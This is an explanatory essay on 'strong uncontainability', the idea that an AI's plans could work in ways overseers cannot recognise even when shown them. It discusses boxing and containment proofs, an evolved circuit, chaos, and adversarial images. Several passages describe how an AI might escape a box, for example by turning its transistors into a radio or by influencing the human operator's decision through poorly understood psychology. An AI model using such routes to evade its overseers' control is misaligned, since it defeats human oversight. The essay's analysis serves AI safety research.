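# Strong uncontainability: AI strategies that people would not recognise as workable even if shown them in advance

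## What strong uncontainability means

Strong uncontainability is a concept from AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. An agent is strongly uncontainable relative to an observer when it can use strategies that the observer would not expect to work even after being told exactly what they are. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's earliest writers, described the idea in 2015. It is a worry because people who supervise a powerful AI system would like to read its plans before it acts on them, and reading a plan gives them little protection if they can't tell what it would do.

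The standard example is about cooling a house. If you asked a householder of the 10th century how people a thousand years later might keep their rooms cool in summer, he might suggest building somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. The stream would help, and he could see why. He would not think of an air conditioner. Even if somebody gave him the exact blueprint for one, he would have no reason to believe that it cools houses, because it relies on physical facts that nobody in his century knows.

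Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles on mathematics and alignment, first defines a weaker condition. An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain, such as chess or house-cooling, when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds or say sharply what it can and can't do. In the strong version, the agent also knows facts that people lack, and can use them to build strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. In a companion piece, Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, strong uncontainability means that the observer doesn't know all the rules of the domain, so he might miss the solution even if it were described to him. He may also be unable to put a low upper limit on how well the agent could do.

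An agent can be strongly uncontainable even if its plans could be explained to people. A strategy, here, is a complete course of action, described exactly but without the reasons why it works. The householder might understand the blueprint after some lessons on pressure, temperature and electric motors. But in Yudkowsky's telling he is shown the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked", so he has neither a demonstration nor an explanation, and he can't judge from the sketch alone whether the plan would work.

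### Four grades

| Grade | Condition | In the householder's case |
|---|---|---|
| Containable | The observer can imagine, or search through, the agent's useful options | A neighbour who knows only shade, shutters and stream water |
| Uncontainable | The agent has useful options that the observer would not have thought of | A builder who proposes a tower to catch the wind, which is new to the householder but sensible once he hears it |
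| Strongly uncontainable | Some of the agent's strategies would not look workable on an exact description, unless the observer also learned background facts | A visitor with the blueprint of an air conditioner |
| Conceptually closed | The observer could not grasp how the strategy works even with all the background facts | The air conditioner, for a chimpanzee |

Containability and its two opposites are properties of agents, while conceptual closure is a property of strategies. It is an open question whether any useful strategy is conceptually closed to people.

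The householder could recognise a wind tower as a workable way to cool his house, but not an air conditioner. In a sense he could imagine an air conditioner too, since a man who doodled machines at random for long enough would eventually draw one, but he could not pick it out from the other doodles. Searching through options only helps someone who can recognise the good ones, and an observer facing a strongly uncontainable agent cannot recognise at least some of them.

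### The same idea in symbols

A little notation keeps the cases apart. It is this text's own, not Yudkowsky's. Let P_O(G | s) be the probability that an observer O gives to some outcome G if somebody carries out strategy s. Let K stand for the background facts, the further truths that O would need in order to see why s works. The strong case is then the one in which

P_O(G | s) is low, and P_O(G | s, K) is high.

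An agent is strongly uncontainable relative to O, in a given domain, if it has strategies there that fit this description.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Let G be "the rooms are cool at noon on a hot day". The householder gives G a 5% chance if nobody does anything and 60% if somebody diverts the stream. When he sees the blueprint, he gives G a 5% chance with the cabinet installed, because he learns nothing from the drawing. Once he learns the background facts K, his estimate rises to 90%. In odds, that is a change from 1 to 19 to 9 to 1, a factor of 171, and all of it comes from K. If he has to choose from the descriptions alone, he picks the stream, even though the cabinet is more likely to cool the rooms.

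G need not be something the observer wants. Suppose the unit runs on a poisonous refrigerant, as some early ones did, and let G be "the family falls ill". The householder might put that at 1% on seeing the blueprint and at 30% (again an invented figure) once he knows about the gas and how pipes leak. Here his ignorance leads him to approve a plan he should have refused. For anyone supervising an AI system, this is the worse error, since rejecting a good plan loses only its benefits.

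K can't include the bare statement that s works or the result of a trial, or else every successful strategy would count as explained. P_O has to be the probability assigned by a real, limited observer, who, unlike an ideal reasoner, can know every relevant fact and still fail to put the facts together. K may therefore have to contain long derivations as well as facts about the world, which makes it broader than Yudkowsky's wording, which refers to facts the observer lacks. The formula also fits conceptual closure badly, because somebody who can't follow K may still take an expert's word for it, and this raises his probability without improving his understanding.

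Finally, s must not include the identity of whoever proposed it. If the householder hears that the cabinet was made by a visitor who has cooled a hundred houses and intends to cool his, he may well raise his estimate to 80% without understanding how the cabinet works.

### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

A set of ideas named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge deals with that last inference, from the agent to the outcome without knowing the strategy. Vinge tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, and Vinge quotes his reply in a passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*: "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out what a much cleverer character would do.

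Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3.5–2.5 in 1997, according to *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026). If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position, you could make those moves yourself and play at least as well as it did. Most people can't play that well, so they can't make those predictions, and neither could the engineers who built the machine. This is called Vingean unpredictability. In general, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones, provided the domain is too complicated for perfect play.

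The rule holds for prediction without machine aid. A reader commenting under the article points out that a person could, in principle, predict every move by working through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. Somebody who did this would in effect be acting as a very slow Deep Blue. The method wouldn't help an observer who has to judge a move before the game is over.

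*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) turns the chess argument into a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, which the definition of superintelligence rules out. The proof rules out little beyond complete prediction. Someone could guess nine in ten of Deep Blue's moves, many of them forced, and still be a weaker player, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can beat chance.

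He also treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for unpredictability, but it seems better to keep the two apart. A person who picks his cooling method by rolling dice is unpredictable, yet the householder can list everything he might do. A chess sacrifice may surprise the whole audience but make sense to the stronger players a minute later, so it was unpredictable without being strongly uncontainable. A strategy can also be predictable but strongly uncontainable. If the householder has watched the visitor carry the same cabinet into every house on the street, but has never gone inside one of those houses, he knows what the visitor will do next but has no idea what the cabinet is for.

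An observer who can't predict an agent's moves may still be able to predict the outcome. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a friend driving you to the airport in a city you don't know. You can't predict which way the car will go at each junction, but you can predict where the journey will end. For that you need to know that your friend wants you to catch your flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough. You don't need to know the city yourself, or even where in it you are starting from. The essay's other example is a chess game between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. A weak player would guess the same next move for either man, since he can only pick the best move he can see, but he still expects Kasparov to win.

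One reader objected that this isn't strange, since someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. That seems right, and it shows where the confidence in the airport case comes from. An observer can make this sort of prediction when they know what the system is aiming at and have reason to think that it is competent. A passenger who isn't sure that the driver is a friend can't predict the turns or the destination. The aim of an advanced AI system is often in doubt, and Yampolskiy notes that in most real-world cases people know the overall goal only in abstract terms, such as making the world better.

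Arbital's article includes a thought experiment that bears on how to read P_O(G | s). For each position, you assign probabilities to Deep Blue's possible moves, such as 5% each if there are 20 legal moves and you know nothing more. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. You have the same expectations about either opponent's next move, but very different expectations about how the game will go. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should conclude that it has found something you missed and that you are in more trouble than you thought. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should conclude that it has picked a bad move by chance and that your prospects have improved.

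So knowing who chose a move gives you evidence about how good it is, apart from anything you can see on the board. The householder reached 80% by the same inference, and an overseer could use it on an AI system's plan that he does not understand. But he would learn only that the plan probably serves the system's goals.

### Rich domains

How much an agent can surprise people depends on where it is acting. Tic-tac-toe on paper has nine squares and at most 362,880 orders in which to fill them, and any attentive adult can learn to play it perfectly. Even the most intelligent agent imaginable can at best draw against that adult. The adult can check every option the agent has, so the agent is containable within this game.

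A domain is rich if its known rules don't let the observer put firm limits on what can be achieved in it. Usually the space of options is also too large and irregular for the observer to search. Size alone isn't enough, because in Arbital's account more computing power must also keep producing better solutions. A vastly superior agent may do no better than a person at guessing a long random password when told only whether each guess is right, since there is one good answer, no hint of where it lies, and no way to compute it.

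A real game of tic-tac-toe, however, has a human opponent and physical surroundings, which give an agent options that the abstract game lacks. It might distract its opponent or bribe him to lose. Yudkowsky gives a deliberately silly extreme example, in which the program makes some of its transistors act as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander $20,000 to punch the human player in the face. The rules forbid none of this because they only cover moves on the board. These extra options make tic-tac-toe against a real opponent a richer domain than Go would be if it existed only as logic, even though Go is a much more complicated game.

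Calling a system containable is partly a claim that its actions will stay inside the domain one has in mind. People make that claim without noticing it. For example, someone who calls a password safe because even a clever guesser would need more than a lifetime to find it is assuming that the guesser can't phone the person who knows it.

A rich domain makes strong uncontainability more likely but does not guarantee it. Strong uncontainability requires rules that the observer doesn't know. A rich domain is likely to have some, but even a vast domain can run on rules that he fully knows.

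### Relative to whom, and in what

Each of the four grades depends on the observer and the setting as well as the agent. A top chess program facing a novice is uncontainable on the board, since the novice can't imagine everything it might do there. In the wider world, as Yudkowsky observes, the same novice contains it easily because he knows it won't knock the board over. The line between what is containable and what isn't would be different for a grandmaster, or for a novice with a chess computer of his own.

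The observer also changes over time. Once the householder has learned the physics, the visitor with the blueprint is no longer strongly uncontainable to him, at least where cooling is concerned, even though the visitor has done nothing. An observer can also be a group, in which case strong uncontainability depends on whether anyone in the group has the facts and can get the others to listen.

An agent can be strongly uncontainable without being more intelligent than the observer. A modern air-conditioning mechanic sent back to the 10th century would be strongly uncontainable to its best minds in the domain of cooling rooms, even though he has the same kind of brain and may well be less intelligent than they are. His advantage is that he knows facts other people have discovered since then. Those facts wouldn't help him in ploughing or falconry, where they would understand any strategy he proposed.

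Similarly, a program may be less competent than people overall and still find things they didn't think of, because it searches possibilities that people find hard to search. Yudkowsky suggests that this explains most of the familiar anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things. These cases establish plain uncontainability at most, since the engineers usually see how the trick works as soon as they look. But they do show that being smarter than people in general is the wrong test for uncontainability.

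### The other meaning of "containment"

In much of the literature on AI risk, containment means physically keeping a system in an isolated environment, often called a box, with limits on what it can sense and do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), for instance, concludes in its section "Uncontainability" that powerful systems are uncontainable because boxing is unlikely to hold them.

The best-known paper on the physical sense is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their proof rests on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can do this for every program and input.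 Suppose a perfect harm-checker could determine whether running any given program would hurt people. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program hurts people if and only if T stops. The harm-checker could therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

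The theorem is correct but has less practical force than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers care about particular ones. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Developers could also build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs inside itself. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate solutions, and say that in practice the error rate can at best be made as small as one likes, but never zero.

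Whichever side is right, that argument doesn't affect strong uncontainability, which concerns whether people would recognise a working strategy if they saw it. The theorem would apply even to a machine whose overseers fully understood every plan it made. A system can also be strongly uncontainable in this cognitive sense while physically contained, like the air-conditioning mechanic in a 10th-century dungeon. A bull loose in the market square is physically uncontained but not strongly uncontainable.

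The two senses are connected when people try to confine an AI in a box. People who certify the box as secure have checked the ways out that they can think of and would recognise as ways out. If the AI knows physics that they don't, they may have missed one, and they might not recognise it even if shown it. Yudkowsky's transistor radio is an example of what they could miss. A computer with no network connection is isolated only if nothing running on it can make its circuits transmit radio signals.

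## Strategies that rest on facts the observer does not know

The householder who sees the blueprint of an air conditioner and does not expect it to work lacks only a few facts. You can count them by following the refrigerant, the fluid that carries the heat, once around the machine.

### The cooling cycle

An air conditioner moves heat from indoors to outdoors. According to Island Breeze, a training programme for technicians, the refrigerant circulates through a closed loop of four parts: an indoor coil, a compressor, an outdoor coil, and a device that lowers the refrigerant's pressure before it returns indoors. Suppose it is 24°C indoors and 35°C outdoors, and the loop contains R-410A, a refrigerant found in many household units. Workzen Academy's *Pressure-Temperature Relationships*, a study guide for technicians, lists the pressure at which R-410A boils at each temperature. Two of its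 figures are enough to explain how the machine works.

In the indoor coil, the liquid refrigerant is at about 9 times atmospheric pressure (118 pounds per square inch on a technician's gauge). At that pressure it boils at 4°C. A fan blows the room's air over the coil, and because the air is much warmer than 4°C, the refrigerant takes heat from it and boils. The householder knows that a liquid cools things as it evaporates, because he has felt wet skin grow cold in a breeze. But he has only seen liquids boil over a fire, and he doesn't know that a liquid's boiling point depends on the pressure.

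The vapour then enters the compressor, where an electric motor squeezes it to about 28 atmospheres (400 pounds on the gauge). This makes it hotter. Air at 20°C would reach about 130°C if its pressure rose by the same factor, roughly 3.1, and no heat escaped. Refrigerant vapour warms less than air, but it still ends up hotter than the street. The householder does not know that compressing a gas heats it, or that electricity can turn a motor. He has used bellows, but they squeeze the air too little for anyone to notice the warming.

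The R-410A then flows through the outdoor coil. At 28 atmospheres it condenses at 49°C, so outdoor air at 35°C is cool enough to turn it back into a liquid. As it condenses, it gives up the heat it took from the room and the heat the compressor added. The householder has seen steam form drops on a cold lid, and he knows that hot things lose heat to cooler air. He doesn't know that a vapour releases the heat it absorbed in boiling when it condenses, or that high pressure lets R-410A condense at 49°C.

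Finally, the liquid passes through a narrow opening and its pressure falls back to 9 atmospheres. At this lower pressure it is too hot to stay liquid, so part of it boils at once and cools the rest to 4°C. Lecture notes from the University of Malta treat the fluid as doing no useful work in this step and exchanging almost no heat with its surroundings. The cold comes from evaporation, which the householder understands once he knows why a drop in pressure makes a liquid boil.

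The observer is missing four facts: boiling points rise with pressure, condensing vapour releases heat, compression heats a gas, and electricity can drive a motor. You could tell him all four in under a minute. Pressure matters most, because it explains three of the four parts. Electricity matters least, because a 10th-century waterwheel could turn the compressor instead.

The facts help him only in combination, though. If he learns only about motors, he knows what makes the cabinet hum but not why it should cool the room. If he learns everything except the effect of pressure, he has a good argument against the design, since it seems to need a fluid that boils in a cool room and condenses in a hot street. His estimate could stay near 5% through three lessons and then jump on the fourth. This is a problem for overseers, because someone who knows most of the background facts can judge a plan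 no better than someone who knows none of them, and will probably be more confident.

### A circuit whose designer could not explain it

Some modern experts have been in the same position as the imaginary householder, faced with a small electronic circuit from the 1990s. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the circuit in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997).

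The circuit had to tell two tones apart. It received a square wave, which switches abruptly between high and low, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the signal, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each of the chip's logic cells reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the waves take about 100,000 times as long to repeat, and many people thought the task couldn't be done.

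The chip was a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array, which is a grid of logic cells that software can rewire. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. A string of 1,800 bits set what each of the 100 cells did and how it connected to its neighbours. He searched for a good string with a genetic algorithm, a procedure that imitates natural selection. It began with 50 random strings. The computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by how much its average output voltage differed between the tones. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias towards high scorers. It usually spliced two parents together, and it added an average of 2.7 random mutations to each new string.

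The best of the original 50 circuits output a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the leading circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 2,550, it was producing waveforms that, as Thompson wrote, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". From about generation 4,100, it did the task without visible error. Thompson stopped at 5,000 generations, after about 250,000 trials of five seconds each. The run took two to three weeks, while he worked on something else.

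Thompson then had a complete diagram of a working circuit, and he tried to find out which parts of it mattered. A program froze cells at a constant value, one at a time, and released any cell whose freezing made the performance worse. This showed that the circuit needed 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet freezing one such cell made the circuit perform much worse. Thompson suggested that these cells might be affecting their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

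The circuit's performance also depended on its temperature and its position on the chip. It worked across the 10-degree range in which it had evolved, but the frequencies at which it switched began to drift when Thompson warmed it with a 60-watt bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. When he loaded the same string into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%.

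Thompson and a colleague, Layzell, later worked hard to explain the circuit. It measures how long each high pulse of the wave lasts, but all activity in the circuit stops within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse. The pulse continues for another 50 microseconds for the high tone or 500 for the low one. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, the output settles on the right answer. Thompson and Layzell tracked the circuit's power consumption, tapped its internal signals one by one and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity during this interval.

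Thompson and Layzell did explain much of how the circuit works. After a pulse, one part of the circuit starts to oscillate in a way that depends on how long the pulse was, and two other parts turn this difference into a steady output. The unconnected cells lie beside the wires between these parts and slightly alter the delays along them, which are critical. They couldn't find what stores the length of the pulse, but guessed that it was an unknown stray capacitance somewhere in the chip that slowly charges or discharges. A simulation of the circuit never worked, however they varied its delays and capacitances, and neither did a copy they built from separate small chips.

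That last result matters most for strong uncontainability, because an engineer with only the diagram and standard tools would have simulated the circuit, seen it fail and rejected it. P_O(G | s) was therefore low for the people best placed to judge. The householder could have learned the facts he lacked from his visitor, but nobody knew the missing facts about the circuit, even when it was working on the bench.

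The circuit is a less pure case than the air conditioner, because the diagram may not have been an exact description. If the circuit depends on quirks of one piece of silicon, those quirks are part of the strategy and a full description would have to list them. But the diagram was complete by the standards of digital design, and the overseers of a real system will also get descriptions at the level their profession regards as complete. The missing fact was probably an ordinary one about one type of chip, and the case does not point to any unknown law of nature.

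Yudkowsky's definition describes an agent that knows things people don't, but the genetic algorithm had no built-in knowledge of silicon. It tried variations on real hardware and kept whatever scored well. The finished circuit fails in simulation, so a search run wholly in that simulation could not have selected it. A quarter of a million trials on the physical chip produced a strategy beyond its designer's understanding.

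Layzell and another researcher, Bird, later evolved oscillators in a similar way. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that even the designs that followed the rules were often impossible to analyse afterwards.

### Why a smarter agent might have such strategies

One of Yudkowsky's two main reasons to expect such strategies is that people understand some important domains only in part, and past discoveries in those domains have often surprised them. His usual example is human psychology. If a domain has rules that people haven't found, an agent that is better at finding rules will probably find some of them and can then build plans on them. Thompson's circuit supports this argument even though a microchip is about as well understood as physical objects get, since people design, manufacture and document it. People understood the chip's logic, but not what its transistors do when a circuit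 breaks the usual design rules.

The argument also assumes that some of the unknown rules are useful, since a domain can be full of undiscovered facts that no plan could exploit. As a working assumption, Yudkowsky suggests treating any superintelligence as having at least a one in three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are as narrow as reporting whether mathematical statements have proofs. That figure is for the weaker condition, and it ought to be lower for strong uncontainability.

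His other reason is historical. People in the 10th century could not have recognised the 20th-century way of cooling a house as workable, although they had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th. The same is largely true of medicine, weapons and communication. If people in every earlier century would have misjudged later methods, it would be odd if we were the first to know all the rules that matter.

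*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, suggests that the ancient Greeks probably believed they understood the physics of their daily lives, and that physicists after Newton did too. A reader replied with the story of Max Planck, who asked the Munich professor Philipp von Jolly whether he should study physics when he left school in 1874. Von Jolly advised against it, saying that almost everything had already been discovered and only a few holes remained. Planck later helped found quantum theory.

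### The objection from accumulated knowledge

The historical argument is meant to show what greater *intelligence* can do, which is an obvious weakness. People in the 20th century were ahead of people in the 10th because they had a thousand more years of experiments, instruments and books, not because they were more intelligent. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a similar point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay on the limits of what intelligence can achieve. By their figures, the scientific revolution made the economy 10,000 times larger and let people measure distances in space a trillion times greater, although human brains were no better than those of hunter-gatherers. On their account, Newton was no smarter than Archimedes but had more earlier work to build on because he lived later.

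I think this objection succeeds against the usual form of the argument. The contrast between the centuries is evidence about a gap in knowledge. A very intelligent machine that had read everything people have written, and could do nothing but think about it, would differ from the visitor with the blueprint because it would start with only the facts we already have.

But the objection is less reassuring than it seems. People accumulate knowledge by having ideas, testing them and keeping the results, and an agent that did this faster than its overseers would come to know things they didn't. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI systems to surpass people in at least some components of scientific discovery, which is how later centuries came to know more than earlier ones. Thompson's search had no general intelligence, but its trials were automatic and took five seconds each, so within three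 weeks it reached a result that its designer couldn't explain. A machine would not have this advantage in a domain where every trial takes ten years.

Barak and Edelman also observe that people needed thousands of years to discover quantum mechanics, but can now teach it to undergraduates. This is a reason to hope that people could learn most background facts once a machine had found them. But it does not help an overseer who has to approve a plan before learning the facts behind it. It is therefore useful to ask whether a particular AI system can gather evidence that its overseers don't see, or gather it faster than they can absorb it. The system's intelligence matters mostly because it affects this ability.

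### Domains with known laws

Some domains leave little room for surprise. We can rule out any plan to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents without hearing the details, however intelligent the planner. A lead atom has 82 protons in its nucleus and a gold atom has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange the electrons around nuclei without changing the nuclei. Nuclear reactions also typically involve far more energy than chemical ones. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 electron volts, while fusing two kinds of hydrogen nucleus releases about 18 million.

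The physicist Sean Carroll makes a much broader claim of this kind in the title of a blog post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (Carroll, 2010). He defends it at length in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (Carroll, 2021). The claim concerns the Core Theory, which combines the known particles and forces with Einstein's account of gravity wherever gravity is weak.

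His argument depends on a feature of modern theories that older ones lacked. Nothing in Newton's law of gravity indicated where it would fail. It might have failed for strong gravity (as it did), for very weak gravity, or at high speeds, and only experiments could settle which. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means it should hold for all particle collisions below some energy. Experiments have tested it up to about 10¹¹ electron volts per particle. Everything in ordinary life, as well as the nuclear reactions in the Sun, happens below about 10⁹.

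A strategy might still rest on an undiscovered particle or force. Carroll argues that any particle that noticeably pushes ordinary matter around can also be created by smashing ordinary matter together, because the theory ties the two processes to each other. An experiment at an older CERN collider measured the number of kinds of light particle that interact at least as strongly as neutrinos do. The result was 2.984, give or take 0.008, which is close to the three kinds of neutrino already known. Even neutrinos hardly affect us, since only about one of the 10²¹ or so that pass through a person in a lifetime hits an atom. Experiments also show that any new force reaching further than a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity, which is itself negligible between objects of human size.

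The post on Computational Complexity objects that what counts as everyday life changes. Our lives now include satellite navigation, which has to allow for relativity, and computer chips, which needed other advances in science. That is a fair point about history, but it doesn't answer Carroll's argument, because he defines everyday life by energy, not habit. His argument does rest on assumptions. It would fail if quantum mechanics or relativity broke down at ordinary energies in some way that nobody has noticed, and he says he is offering good reasons, not proof. The reasons seem very good to me. They also answer the historical argument, because von Jolly had no comparable reasons for his view.

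If Carroll is right, strategies that need new fundamental physics are unlikely. He adds that the last discovery at that level to find a use in technology was arguably the pion, in 1947. However, neither of the strategies described above needed new physics. The link between pressure and boiling point follows from the behaviour of atoms, but the householder, given the equation of the Core Theory, still couldn't work out how to cool a room. Thompson's circuit ran at energies far inside the range that Carroll calls completely understood, yet two specialists with the chip in front of them could not explain how it kept time. Carroll calls it "ludicrous" to suppose that we understand the higher levels, such as psychology and economics, because we understand particles.

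The same gap appears in the blog's best example, the question of whether we know enough physics to say if anyone can build large quantum computers capable of breaking today's encryption. One reader classes that question as engineering, along with earthquake prediction. Either way, someone who knows all the basic laws may still not know which machines will work.

Known laws therefore limit *outcomes*, most effectively when the means are specified. Chemistry can't turn lead into gold, but particle accelerators can, in minute quantities and at enormous expense, and an agent that only wanted gold could buy it. An overseer can use the laws to reject a promise of free energy, but not to work out what an unfamiliar machine does if it breaks none of them.

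### The Fermi paradox

The Fermi paradox suggests another limit. The galaxy is old and has a great many stars, yet we see no sign of other civilisations. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel, this would be harder to explain, because civilisations from much further away could have reached us by now. The lack of any sign is therefore some evidence that even the most capable agents our universe permits would lack powers of that sort.

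An empty sky is weak evidence that faster-than-light travel is impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give a 3% chance to such travel being possible, and think the sky would look this empty with probability 20% if it is possible and 60% if it isn't. Seeing an empty sky divides the odds by three, which lowers your estimate to about 1%. This result depends heavily on the 20%. If you think civilisations are so rare that we may be alone, the sky would be empty either way, and you learn almost nothing.

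More importantly, this reasoning only applies to powers whose effects would be visible across interstellar distances. A civilisation with a remarkable new way to cool houses or persuade voters would look the same from Earth as one without it. The Fermi paradox is therefore almost no help in judging the plans that an overseer on Earth is likely to see.

### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its present state grow exponentially. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos puts a low ceiling on some abilities, however intelligent the agent is. In their standard example, the weather, detailed simulations of the atmosphere do worse beyond about ten days than a guess from historical records for the same place. Some uncertainty always remains, if only from quantum effects, so no amount of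 thinking removes the problem.

Better measurement extends prediction only slowly. In pinball, according to the online essay *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. If an agent measures the starting position a million times more precisely than you do, it can predict only between eight and nine more collisions (log(1,000,000)/log(5)).

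Barak and Edelman argue that the returns to intelligence shrink as plans reach further into the future and involve more people, so an AI engineer would be worth more than an AI chief executive. They cite Swedish army entrance tests, in which men who became heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and men who became doctors scored about 1.2. If quick thinking were the key to running a company, they say, the heads of companies ought to come from the very top of the range. I put little weight on this evidence, because the scores compare people with other people within a narrow range of ability and are hardly any guide to an agent far outside it.

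The chaos argument is sound within limits. It makes strongly uncontainable plans less likely to work when they rely on a long chain of moves and countermoves, each dependent on a forecast that nobody can make. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that this sort of reasoning proves too much, because people live in the same chaotic world and still make plans that work. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which would have to be true for a machine to do little better.

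A planner can also work around a system it can't predict. A double pendulum, two rods hinged end to end, swings chaotically, but a rapid enough vibration at its base holds it upright, where its position is easy to predict. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes the related point that a good planner would come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. Installing an air conditioner is such a plan. Neither the householder nor his visitor can say how hot it will be three weeks from now, but the visitor doesn't need to, because the machine will cool the room on any hot day.

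Barak and Edelman's argument leaves open the possibility of such strategies, because they expect the power of AI to lie in work that people can judge on its own merits, such as the design of a bridge. But the householder's mistake was in judging an unfamiliar design. A reader of their essay adds that a machine needs only one strategy of this kind to work to have an advantage over people, while the case for safety has to cover all of them.

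Chaos may protect people most when an AI tries to predict a person's behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder even for a superintelligence. They say the question is unsolved. Single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions and regularly in others, and nobody yet knows how much the small uncertainties in them affect what a person does.

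## Human minds as a poorly understood domain

An AI system confined in a box might need to change only one decision, the operator's choice to keep it there, even if nobody could steer a person's decisions for a year. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence could change that decision by means the operator would not understand.

Yudkowsky makes this argument in item 36 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He again uses the example of an air conditioner, here shown to people in the 13th century, before discussing the brain. He argues that people understand brains poorly and that brains react in strange ways, as in optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages. A superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at tic-tac-toe on paper, but in a contest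 over the person's mind, he expects it to win with a strategy that would make no sense to the person even if they saw it. He concludes that boxing can work only on relatively weak systems, because "the human operators are not secure systems". DeepMind researchers who answered a survey about the list largely agreed with this item.

Afterimages are the simplest of his examples. If you stare at a red square for half a minute and then look at a white wall, you see a pale blue-green square. Somebody who had never had an afterimage would not expect this from the instructions alone, so for them the trick fits the definition of a strongly uncontainable strategy. But seeing an afterimage doesn't change what people do. Mania and psychosis do change behaviour, but nobody has shown how to bring them on reliably with words or pictures. The list shows that brains react in ways people didn't foresee, but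 not that an outsider can use those reactions to get a result they choose.

### What would confirm the claim

Item 36 is about strategies that people wouldn't understand, which is a weaker condition than not expecting them to work. Doctors used general anaesthetics for generations with little idea of how they worked, but they expected the patient to fall asleep because they had seen it happen many times. Strong uncontainability requires an influence that surprises even people who know exactly what it consists of.

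To test the claim directly, researchers could show psychologists or professional persuaders the exact message or picture, ask them to predict how it will affect other people, and then try it. A large effect would support the claim if the experts had predicted little or none. They should predict its effect on others because a persuasive message might also persuade the experts. They also shouldn't know that a powerful AI system produced it, since that would be a clue. The best experiments on perception and persuasion did not collect such forecasts, but they give a fair idea of how the forecasts would have turned out.

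### Altered pictures

In a well-known attack on neural networks that recognise objects, a program alters the pixels in a photo of an elephant so slightly that people still see an elephant, but the network calls it a clock. The program works out how each pixel affects the probability that the network gives to "clock", then changes each one in the direction that raises that probability. It limits how much each pixel can change, so the picture looks much the same. People who notice the changes usually take them for noise.

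*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether image changes designed to fool neural networks also affect people. In the first experiment, 38 people glimpsed altered pictures and chose between the correct label, such as "dog", and the alteration's target, such as "cat". They made roughly 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than when the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down, which largely removes its effect on networks. But the changes were fairly large, up to 32 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and may have covered up details that people needed.

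The later experiments used smaller changes, had nearly 400 participants each, and let people look for as long as they liked. In one of them, participants saw two copies of the same photo, such as an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked which copy looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Neither copy looked like a cat or a truck, but people chose the one altered towards the named object more often than chance, by about 5 to 7 percentage points on average. When no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps, they chose it 52% of the time. A neural network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. If the alteration either determines a person's choice or leaves them to guess at random, 52% means that it determined one choice in 25.

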